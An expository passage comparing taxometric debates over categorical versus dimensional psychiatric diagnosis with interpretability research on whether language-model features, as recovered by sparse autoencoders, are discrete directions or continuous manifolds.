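The researcher's name for the construct may also be wrong. Scores on a "depression" scale that asks cancer patients only about sleep, appetite and fatigue could form a perfect continuum of physical illness. Categories can be misnamed too. If Golden and Meehl had not known that their sample contained men and women, they might have reported a taxon of people with feminine interests and proposed a theory to explain it.

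### Diagnosis without natural boundaries

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) is an alternative to diagnosis by category. Its developers use factor analysis to find which symptoms occur together and arrange the resulting dimensions in levels. Distress and fear, for example, are separate parts of a broader "internalizing" spectrum. A patient gets a profile of scores instead of a list of disorders.

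Factor analysis produces dimensions even from data with two groups, so HiTOP's own analyses cannot show that dimensions are the right choice. Better evidence is that taxometric studies rarely find categories, although a condition such as alcohol use disorder might be an exception.

Dimensions can also explain why so many patients have more than one diagnosis. If two normally distributed traits correlate at 0.6 and people in the top tenth on each trait receive a diagnosis, about 39 percent of people with one diagnosis will also have the other. That is nearly four times the rate in the whole population, but these patients need not have two separate illnesses. Meehl thought the idea of co-occurring disorders was clearly meaningful only for well-established taxa.

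A continuum can still need a cutoff. Blood pressure has no natural boundary, but a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe a drug. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* notes that the cutoff on a continuum has to come from criteria outside the diagnosis. For blood pressure, these include strokes and heart attacks. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of strokes, and its side effects do as much harm as one extra stroke for every 200 patients. Treatment then does more good than harm for anyone whose risk of a stroke is above 2 percent. A drug whose side effects did half as much harm would lower that threshold to 1 percent.

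Few psychiatric thresholds have a comparable justification. Aftab quotes Robert Spitzer, who led the third edition of the American manual, on why a depression diagnosis requires five symptoms: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." The manual requires 12 months of grief for prolonged grief disorder. Its editors reportedly chose a longer period than the research supported because they feared a public backlash.

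Even after finding a taxon, a clinic would still have to choose whom to treat, because indicators can be wrong. In the earlier example with three questions, a person who says yes to one of them has a 9 percent chance of belonging to the taxon. If missing a member is 20 times as bad as treating a nonmember, the clinic should treat anyone whose chance is above about 5 percent, including this person. The hitmax cut, which weights both errors equally, would exclude them.

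### The case for keeping categories

The committee planning the next edition of the manual defends categories on practical grounds. In a passage Aftab quotes, it writes that "clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options." Categories also give clinicians a common language. But a doctor can record blood pressure as a number and still make a yes-or-no decision about treatment. Therapy, medication and hospital admission may also call for different cutoffs, and a single diagnosis provides only one.

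Haeffel and colleagues (2022), in *Folk Classification and Factor Rotations*, object to HiTOP itself, arguing that symptoms that occur together need not share a cause, just as a whale looks like a shark but is more closely related to a cow. They recommend that clinics keep the existing manual while researchers develop a classification based on theory. Their objection is good, but it also applies to the manual, since most of its disorders are groups of symptoms too.

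*The Practical Kinds Model as a Pragmatist Theory of Classification* argues that diagnostic categories can be justified without natural boundaries. On this view, there can be several valuable ways to classify the same patients, though some are better than others. A dimensional finding doesn't undermine a category that people keep because it is useful, but it does count against research that compares "cases" with "controls" as if they were two kinds of people.

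The members of a taxon can differ widely, so some critics of categories overstate their case, too. *Psychological problems, biomedical models, and stigma*, for example, claims that a taxonic diagnosis implies that everyone who receives it is fundamentally similar.

### Where the revision of the DSM stands

The American Psychiatric Association is planning the next edition of its Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), to follow the current DSM-5-TR. In October 2026, Mirhom was still arguing, in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, for a new diagnosis in the next update.

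In January 2026, the association set out its plans for the DSM in five papers, which *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) summarizes. According to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, the association has no strict timeline and wants the manual to be an online "living document". By May, Psychiatric News had reported in *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) that "Scientific" would replace "Statistical" in the manual's title.

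The committee accepts that many symptoms lie on a spectrum of severity and that the manual's diagnoses are not natural kinds, but it would keep the diagnoses and add more dimensional information. In *The Future of DSM*, Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026) propose that clinicians choose either a broad category, such as psychosis, or a specific diagnosis. Clinicians would also rate severity and record problems such as anxiety that occur across many disorders. The fifth edition already included some dimensional measures, but in a back section that many readers treated as optional.

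Aftab thinks the committee's idea of a dimension is underdeveloped, because it is little more than a continuous score. He recommends including HiTOP in an appendix and indicating how well research supports each diagnosis.

Taxometric findings could be part of that information. Öngür and colleagues give the example of a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder, prolonged grief disorder and alcohol use disorder, each rated for severity. Alcohol use disorder is one of the six candidate taxa, whereas Haslam and colleagues count post-traumatic stress disorder among the anxiety disorders, which have almost never looked taxonic in studies using the CCFI. The proposed format would record both in the same way, so it would not show a clinician which is more likely to have a natural boundary.

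## Does dictionary learning assume that a model's features are separate directions?

Researchers face a version of Meehl's problem when they infer a language model's unlabeled variables, such as the language of a text or the day of the week it mentions, from measurements of the network. Dictionary learning, a popular technique for this, assumes that each internal state of the network can be described as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, much as cluster analysis assumes groups. A good fit is not evidence that the network's own variables form a list, because sums of directions can also approximate a continuum.

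### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation. The list has 768 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Mistral 7B, a larger model. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers.

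A feature is something the model itself represents, such as whether a text is in French. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the model's internal state lies further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah traces the idea to a well-known result with word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into the claim that features combine linearly to form the internal state and the claim that a linear formula can read each feature back out.

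A model probably needs far more features than it has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, the features fit in the same space because their directions are nearly perpendicular. A high-dimensional space has room for many such directions. Cosine similarity is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, and for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions its magnitude is typically only about 0.016. The features interfere little with each other as long as few are present at once.

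A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover the list of directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an internal state x into a strength for each item on the list:

a = ReLU(Wx + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the strengths to rebuild the state:

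x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_N d_N + c

Each d is an atom, a learned direction of length 1, and c is a constant. The state at the word "mardi" in a French email might come out as 6 times an atom for French text, plus 4 times an atom for Tuesday, plus smaller amounts of a hundred others. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest strengths, or set every strength below a learned threshold to zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses SAEs with tens of thousands of atoms or more, with hundreds active at a time.

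An SAE therefore describes every internal state using a finite list of directions. Only a few are active at once, and each has a single strength. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) notes that the design of such a tool matches the geometry that researchers assume the network has.

### Two meanings of "discrete"

Calling features discrete can mean that each one is either present or absent. Most text is not in French, so a French feature would be zero for most tokens and positive, to varying degrees, for the rest. It would resemble a taxon with a low base rate and variation inside it. (This comparison is our own and does not come from the research on SAEs.)

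But the zeros in an SAE are weak evidence of a real boundary, because the encoder creates them. ReLU turns negative values into zeros even if the values run smoothly from negative to positive. A design that keeps the 64 largest strengths sets the 65th to zero even if it is almost as large. A learned threshold sets every strength below it to zero, which leaves a gap, so a histogram would show two groups whatever the underlying variable looked like. A court's cutoff on a psychopathy scale creates two groups of offenders in the same way.

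The variation in strength also carries information. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced every strength to be 0 or 1, mainly in transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs but predict the output of one part of a network from its input. This made the reconstructions worse. The average atom became easier to interpret, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to atoms that fire often. Some of the binary atoms fired on more than half of tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no ordinary atom fired on more than 10 percent.

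Weak activation also doesn't always mean that an atom's feature is mildly present. One ordinary atom in their study fired on documentation inside Python code over the top 70% of its range, but on all sorts of text at lower strengths. Counting every token that activates the atom as a member of the taxon would misclassify many of them.

"Discrete" can also mean that features are separate items on a list rather than points on a continuum. French and Finnish could well be separate items, but temperatures and years seem more likely to lie on a continuum. A feature can be discrete in the first sense but not the second. Most text mentions no day of the week, but when a text does, the model's state might lie anywhere on a circle that runs from Monday to Sunday and back. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) allows for this by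 grouping directions into blocks. Each block is active or inactive as a whole, but the position inside an active block can follow a continuous variable, such as how far a robot's gripper is open.

A circle of weekdays would be consistent with the linear representation hypothesis as Olah understands it. Olah thinks earlier statements of the hypothesis mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if they add when they occur together and scale up as they become more intense. A circle can meet both conditions if the angle gives the day and the distance from the center gives the intensity. Each day then has its own ray from the center, but so does every point between two days, and no ray is more basic than the rest. Olah considers linearity the deeper claim and expects most research methods to need little change if multidimensional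 features exist.

The assumption that features form a list matters more when interpreting the atoms. If a researcher labels one atom "Tuesday" and another "Wednesday", the labels imply that the model has two separate features, when it may have a single feature with many possible values.

### Why a good fit does not test the assumption

Suppose that a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and that all times are equally common. A researcher spaces n atoms evenly around the circle and lets only the nearest atom fire for each point. If a point lies at an angle φ from its atom, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. The angle is never larger than π/n, and the average error over the whole circle is

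½ − ½ · sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)

This comes to 0.18 for 4 atoms, 0.05 for 8 and 0.006 for 24. The 24 atoms explain 99.4 percent of the variance, and a researcher who inspected them would find one for each hour of the day. Labeling each atom with its hour would be accurate, but the circle does not consist of 24 parts. There is no true number of atoms, and adding another 24 would reduce the error further.

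Cluster analysis has the same problem. In a normal distribution with no groups, the best two clusters explain 64 percent of the variance, four explain 88 percent, and eight explain 97 percent.

If two atoms can be active at once, four atoms that point up, down, left and right are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. The sparsity penalty still favors a larger dictionary, because a point close to one atom needs only a small contribution from a second.

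| Atoms on the circle | 4 | 8 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, one atom at a time | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Average sum of strengths, exact fit with two atoms | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.006 |

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a feature spreads evenly in all directions of its subspace, adding atoms lowers the penalized loss even when the existing atoms can already reconstruct the feature perfectly. Their proof does not cover designs that keep only the few largest strengths.

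They also show that if fewer atoms can fire at once than the feature has dimensions, the number of atoms needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. On a circle with one atom firing at a time, halving the largest permitted distance between a point and its reconstruction roughly doubles the number of atoms needed. For a feature that fills six dimensions, the same halving multiplies their lower bound on the number of atoms by 32.

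Trained SAEs can behave this way too. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle, and the loss kept falling slowly as they added dozens of atoms. But when they also varied the points' distance from the center, as differences in a feature's intensity would, the loss stopped falling at about two atoms per dimension. A likely reason is that a ReLU encoder uses a threshold to pick out a narrow arc, and no single threshold suits both weak and strong points. Real SAEs may therefore split continua less than the circle results suggest.

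Like the fit itself, a smooth improvement in fit as atoms are added doesn't reveal the structure, because a long list of rare features and a continuum would both produce it. A feature with one direction and a fixed strength needs only one atom, whereas more atoms can keep improving the fit to a circle, but a researcher sees only the total loss over all features. Michaud and colleagues show that this total can fall smoothly even if every feature is discrete, because each new atom represents a rarer feature. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, each doubling of the number of atoms cuts the loss from missing features by about 29 percent.

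### The closest counterpart to a taxometric test

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, turned earlier speculation about multidimensional features into a definition and a way to search for them. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two lower-dimensional parts that meet either of these conditions:

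- The parts are statistically independent, which makes the feature separable. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts do not occur together, which makes the feature a mixture. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it into lower-dimensional features. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other (each horizontal position allows at most two vertical ones) and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

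Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close the data come to meeting them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other, so a low value means the feature is close to separable. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a single narrow, straight band, and a high value suggests a mixture.

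To find candidates in GPT-2 Small, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 atoms into 1,000 clusters with similar directions. They rebuilt the internal states from one cluster's atoms at a time and calculated both indices for the resulting points. Three clusters formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. On a score that combined the two indices, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. The researchers had already picked out these circles by eye, so the ranks mainly test whether the indices can detect known examples. When the indices were combined in another way, the months ranked 105th.

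Like a taxometric procedure, the indices use the shape of a joint distribution and not just its overall correlations. (This comparison is also ours.) But they test whether several dimensions belong together, not whether the points along them form groups. With the band width that Engels and colleagues used, the mixture index would be similar for a perfect circle (about 0.22) and for seven separate points spaced evenly around the circle (about 0.29).

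The weekdays in their pictures sit at seven separate places with nothing in between, so Engels and colleagues also tested for continuity by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase lay closer to the previous day on the circle, and the late phrase lay closer to the next. Olah suggests a similar test of whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. The Mistral result is better evidence for a continuum than either index, although it covers only one feature in one model.

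The study also had no equivalent of taxometric comparison data. Engels and colleagues tried the indices on artificial features and ranked the real clusters against each other. A taxometric researcher would also want to score a set of separate directions with the same frequencies and strengths as each real cluster.

The search may have missed features as well. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B and found clear circles only for days and months. They could not tell whether other multidimensional features were rare or just hard to detect. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that atoms for the same continuum need not point in similar directions. They group atoms by their tendency to fire together or to exclude each other.

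Dalili and Mahdavi change the dictionary by replacing single atoms with groups of directions, as does the block-sparse design in *Structuring Sparsity*. According to *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), blocks still split some continua.

### Where the comparison with psychology fails

Researchers can read every number in a network's internal state exactly, whereas a psychologist has to infer depression from answers that may be wrong. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar point that researchers have to infer people's categories from behavior but can examine a model's geometry directly. A model's features are still unobserved, though, because nobody knows in advance which directions to measure.

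Samples are also nearly unlimited. Engels and colleagues trained their Mistral SAEs on more than a billion tokens, so a feature present in one token out of 10,000 would have about 100,000 cases, far more than the 50 that taxometric researchers often struggle to find. Some features may still be too rare. Olah notes that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but not for the small coffee shops that the model, Claude, also knew about. He estimates that there may be at least 100 times as many more.

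A huge sample can still have misleading gaps. English has only seven names for days, so prompts that refer to times only by those names will produce seven clusters, even if the model can represent every hour of the week. Psychologists create false categories in a similar way when they recruit only patients and healthy volunteers. They have to find people with moderate depression to fill that gap, whereas a researcher studying a model can write new prompts.

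Researchers can also test a model by changing its internal state. When Engels and colleagues moved the state for a weekday to another point on the circle, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed their answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole state. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so finding a shape in a model does not show that the model uses it for a given task.

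The biggest obstacle to using taxometrics on a network is that the network's features overlap. A psychologist starts with several indicators of one construct, but each of the 4,096 numbers in a Mistral state can reflect many features, and any shared feature could make two numbers covary. A researcher would first have to isolate one feature, either with prompts that hold everything else constant or with an SAE. Prompts can leave gaps in the feature's range, and an SAE adds zeros of its own, so either method could create the categories the researcher is testing for.

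A search found no studies that apply taxometric procedures to the internal states of neural networks. The closest study was *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, which used methods from the psychology of perception to study how six language models represent numbers. It found that the representations are warped where the number of digits changes, as between 9 and 10.

Even with one isolated feature, the standard procedures could give the wrong answer, because they were not designed for circles. Suppose a researcher measures points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 along three axes, at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. All three measurements correlate positively, as good indicators do. But a slice through the middle of the ring contains one piece at the top and another at the bottom, which look like two groups, while a slice at either edge contains only one piece. The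 MAXCOV curve, averaged over the three possible inputs, therefore peaks at about 0.21 in the middle and falls to zero at the ends. The MAMBAC curve is an arch that rises from 0.74 to 0.95, and L-Mode shows two humps, because a ring viewed from the side looks densest at its edges. All three procedures would indicate a category, although the points form a continuum. A researcher would have to include a ring among the simulated comparison populations to rule out this mistake.

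## What have tests found: separate directions or continuous manifolds?

Language models represent some quantities along continuous curves, and SAEs tend to break those curves into pieces. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sets of prompts that differ in one quantity, such as a person's age, and recorded the model's internal state at the last token. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the states vary most, to see how the states were arranged.

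The states for 99 ages formed a line, and so did the states for 150 temperatures. Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, and colors a bowl-shaped surface with hue changing around it. Researchers use the term "feature manifold" for such a set of states, along which a feature varies continuously. The weekday prompts also gave a time of day, so they covered the gaps between the seven days.

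Bhalla and colleagues build on evidence that these shapes reflect symmetries in the statistics of text. For example, if the contexts of Monday and Tuesday are about as similar as those of Tuesday and Wednesday, and so on around the week, then a ring can place all neighboring days the same distance apart.

They also moved the model's state along the manifolds to see how its output changed. For temperature, they had the model continue a sentence about the weather and tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot". The probabilities changed smoothly as the state moved, so the model seems to use the manifold.

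The smoothness is weak evidence for a continuum, because a network's output probabilities always vary continuously with its internal state. Moving gradually from the average state for French text to the average state for Finnish would also change the output gradually, even if no real text produced a state in between. Bhalla and colleagues steered only continuous features, so their experiment can't show how separate features would have behaved.

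### Capturing a manifold or tiling it

An SAE can represent a manifold in two main ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of atoms fires at every point on the manifold, and their strengths act as coordinates. In the second, tiling, each atom fires on only one stretch of the manifold. Some brain cells work similarly, each firing when an animal is in a certain part of its surroundings.

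Tiling is called shattering when it is tidy and dilution when it is untidy. In dilution, several redundant atoms with overlapping ranges cover each stretch.

| | Atoms used for the manifold | Atoms that fire at one point | How pairs of atoms behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About one per dimension | All of them | They fire together |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few | They exclude each other |
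| Dilution | Many more | An overlapping subset | Some fire together, others exclude each other |

Strict capture is harder for an SAE than it appears from the table, because atoms cannot have negative strengths. Two perpendicular atoms can reach only a quarter of a circle centered on zero, and reaching the whole circle takes at least three. So an SAE that uses slightly more atoms than dimensions is not necessarily breaking up the manifold.

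### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data. They made 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed them at random angles in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial state was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms on these states and varied the number of atoms that could be active at once from 3 to 25.

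When very few atoms could fire, unrelated shapes shared the same atoms. With somewhat more, compact groups of atoms captured individual shapes, but with many more, the shapes were diluted across atoms. The capture score, which measures how well a small group of atoms reconstructs a shape, was best when about four atoms could fire.

That optimum is odd because four randomly chosen shapes together span ten or eleven dimensions on average, so four active atoms can't supply a full set of coordinates for all of them. The score doesn't require the whole group to fire at every point, so it can be high even when the SAE doesn't meet the strict definition of capture. When Bhalla and colleagues looked at which atoms fired together, the groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active atoms. The test supports the claim that the number of active atoms matters, but it doesn't identify one best setting.

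It was also easier than the problem in a language model. The 48 shapes together span at most 126 dimensions, which just fit into the 128 available, whereas a language model probably has far more features than dimensions.

### Dilution in a real model

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama, using 500 million tokens. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and most of the SAEs let about 64 to 256 atoms fire at once. The researchers reconstructed each known manifold from a growing number of atoms. The fit kept improving well after the number of atoms passed the manifold's number of dimensions, then leveled off, so the SAEs had not captured the manifolds compactly. The researchers classify this result as dilution.

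The weekday atoms tiled the circle, each responding most strongly to one region. Many of the year atoms did not follow this pattern. Some fired every ten years and so marked the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. An atom that fires for 1907, 1917 and 1927 covers several distant places on the helix. It could represent scattered parts of a continuum, or it could reflect a separate feature for the digit 7, which the model would need for many other numbers.

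Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another. Individual atoms matched poorly between SAEs, but the positions that the atoms jointly assigned to points on a manifold matched well. One would expect this result if different SAEs cut the same continuum in different places, so a label on a single atom may describe where one SAE happened to cut.

### Finding a manifold from the atoms that tile it

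If an SAE has divided a manifold among many atoms, a researcher has to work out which atoms belong together. Bhalla and colleagues used a model from physics, the Ising model, which describes how the on-off states of many units depend on each other. They recorded each atom as s = 1 if it fired and s = −1 if it did not, and fitted

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

Here hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Suppose there are only two atoms, each firing on 10 percent of tokens. If they are unrelated, they fire together on 1 percent of tokens and J is 0. If they fire together on 5 percent, J is 0.71, and if they fire together on 0.1 percent, J is −0.63. With many atoms, the model also separates direct links from those that run through a third atom.

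A program then sorts the atoms into groups with strong positive or negative couplings and checks whether each group's activity varies mainly along a few dimensions. In Llama, this method recovered the manifolds for temperature, color and political bias. It also found one nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Grouping atoms by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well, but the comparison covered only nine atoms, three each for colors, days and temperature. Bhalla and colleagues consider recovery possible but unreliable, because atoms with several roles make the pattern less clear.

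The method also has trouble telling categories from a continuum, because separate categories exclude each other just as tiles of a continuum do. A text in French is seldom also in Finnish, so atoms for languages would have negative couplings even if no continuum connected the languages. Checking the number of dimensions helps when there are many categories, since ten unrelated directions do not fit into a plane. But three equally distant categories form a triangle in a plane and could be mistaken for a coarsely tiled circle.

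### Can tiling crowd out rare features?

Splitting a manifold may also use up atoms that an SAE needs for other features. Suppose a manifold is active on one token in ten, and a rarer feature on one token in a million. On a token where the manifold is active, an extra tile might reduce the loss by only a ten-thousandth as much as a new atom for the rare feature would on a token where that feature is active. Averaged over all tokens, the tile would still reduce the loss ten times as much. Training would favor the tile, although a researcher would learn more from the new feature.

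Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that n atoms leave a loss on each feature proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, extra tiles soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features an SAE finds grows in proportion to its number of atoms, N. If β is smaller, the number of features grows only as

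N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many atoms finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

β depends on the manifold's shape, and was about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. The loss soon stops falling for features that also vary in strength, and Engels and colleagues saw such variation in real models. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that real SAEs avoid the problem.

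The paper's estimates of α are less certain. One is 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often atoms fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. But those frequencies fell only as about 1/i^0.57 to 1/i^0.74, which gives a negative α under the paper's own formula. With a negative α, tiling would not crowd out rare features. Another rough estimate, based on how language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34. Neither method measures the frequencies of a model's true features, and the paper leaves the question open.

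A more direct check is to compare the atoms with each other. If thousands of atoms tiled a manifold with few dimensions, neighboring atoms would point in almost the same direction. Few atoms in the Gemma SAEs had such a close neighbor. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but when Michaud and colleagues examined these in one SAE, the neighbors never fired. This counts against extreme tiling but not against the moderate kind that Bhalla and colleagues found, because evenly spaced tiles on a circle don't reach a similarity of 0.97 until there are 26 of them.

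### How a production model counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a manifold through a whole computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The computation predicts line breaks in text with limited line width, such as many emails and source files. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains and how long lines are in the document, and work out whether the next word will fit.

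The researchers began with dictionary learning, using an SAE-like model with 10 million atoms. Ten of the atoms tracked the character count. One fired at counts of about 35 to 55, another at about 45 to 65, and those for higher counts covered wider ranges. For most counts, two of the ten atoms were active.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's internal state at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisted curve, and six dimensions contained 95 percent of their variance. The ten atoms reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks near each atom.

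A linear formula could also predict the count from the internal state with an R² of 0.985. This fit is consistent with the model storing the count along either a straight direction or a winding curve, because a curve can also advance steadily along one axis, as a spiral staircase does.

Although the count is a whole number, the model's states along the curve do not seem to form 150 distinct groups, one for each count. When the researchers trained a classifier to name the exact count, it was typically off by about five characters, so the states for neighboring counts overlap heavily.

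The model also uses this curve. Replacing the part of the state in the six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions seriously worsened its predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The model computes how close the end of the line is by comparing the character count with the line width. It does this with attention heads, parts of the network that match one token's state against another's. A head rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other when a certain number of characters remain.

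A simplified version shows why a winding curve is useful. Suppose that count and width are both angles on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, and that a head turns the count forward by 10 degrees. With five characters remaining, this lines the count up with the width, so their match, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is 1. With 20 characters remaining, they are 30 degrees apart and the match is still 0.87, too close to 1 to distinguish the two cases well. On a second circle that turns five times as fast, the same difference is 150 degrees and the match is −0.87. The average over both circles is 1 with five characters remaining and 0 with 20.

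Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve's shape as this kind of trade-off. A single dimension would not distinguish the counts well enough, and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much space. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps the counts distinguishable while taking up little space.

They regard the ten atoms and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same representation. The curve made it easier to see how the model compares two lengths, but they found the curve by first finding the atoms. Their first attempts without atoms had made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

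The atoms were also less arbitrary than tiles on an ideal circle would be. Similar atoms appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, though some split according to the width of the line. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports atoms with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models, and notes that automatic labels often miss their role in counting. Labeling each atom separately can easily obscure what the atoms represent together.

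### Do neurons with one clear job contradict this?

Researchers increasingly argue for separate units, but the units they mean are neurons, not SAE atoms. The manifolds described so far are in the residual stream, the running internal state that passes from layer to layer. In each layer, thousands of neurons take this state as input, and each adds to it. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

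Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on how heavily weak activations are weighted and what counts as one job.

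*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related Qwen model and found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A complete description of one step would be very long, even if every neuron had a clear function.

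Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama fires for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes "John".

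Neurons that each have one clear job can still produce a continuous manifold. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's internal state (the residual stream). A neuron that fired only when a line had 35 to 55 characters would have one clear job, and several such neurons with overlapping ranges could write a smooth curve into the residual stream. Linsefors (2026) likewise argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

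Neurons may therefore be tiles themselves, and they would be better tiles than SAE atoms in one way, because the boundaries between them don't depend on how someone trained an SAE. The network itself sets those boundaries by applying its nonlinear step to each neuron separately.

Cammarata found a pattern that resembles tiling. In small image models, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while larger models have separate neurons for specific cars. Larger models may be dividing a continuum into finer pieces, or small models may have to combine distinct car types in one neuron. Deciding between these explanations would require images that change gradually from one type of car to another.

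Studies of strong activations could also miss a continuum. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of their activation range, where descriptions of the neurons also work best. If a researcher keeps only the strongest activations of two overlapping tiles, the region between them disappears and two separate features remain. Psychologists who discard the middle scorers on a questionnaire can create a false category in the same way.

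The small rise in loss does not rule this out, because it is an average over all kinds of text. It could hide damage to a rarely needed continuum such as the character count, which matters mostly at the ends of lines.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would run artificial features of both kinds, separate and continuous, through the same steps as the real data, as taxometric researchers do with comparison data. For the days of the week, one artificial data set could fill a whole circle and the other could contain only seven evenly spaced points on it. Both sets have the same averages and covariances, so PCA would find the same plane in each, and only the gaps between the points would distinguish them.

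Noise can hide those gaps. On a circle of radius 1, neighboring days lie 0.87 apart. Two equal groups show two humps only if they are more than two standard deviations apart, so the dips between days would vanish once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.43. A third data set should give each day its own perpendicular direction, which is closer to what the list view assumes.

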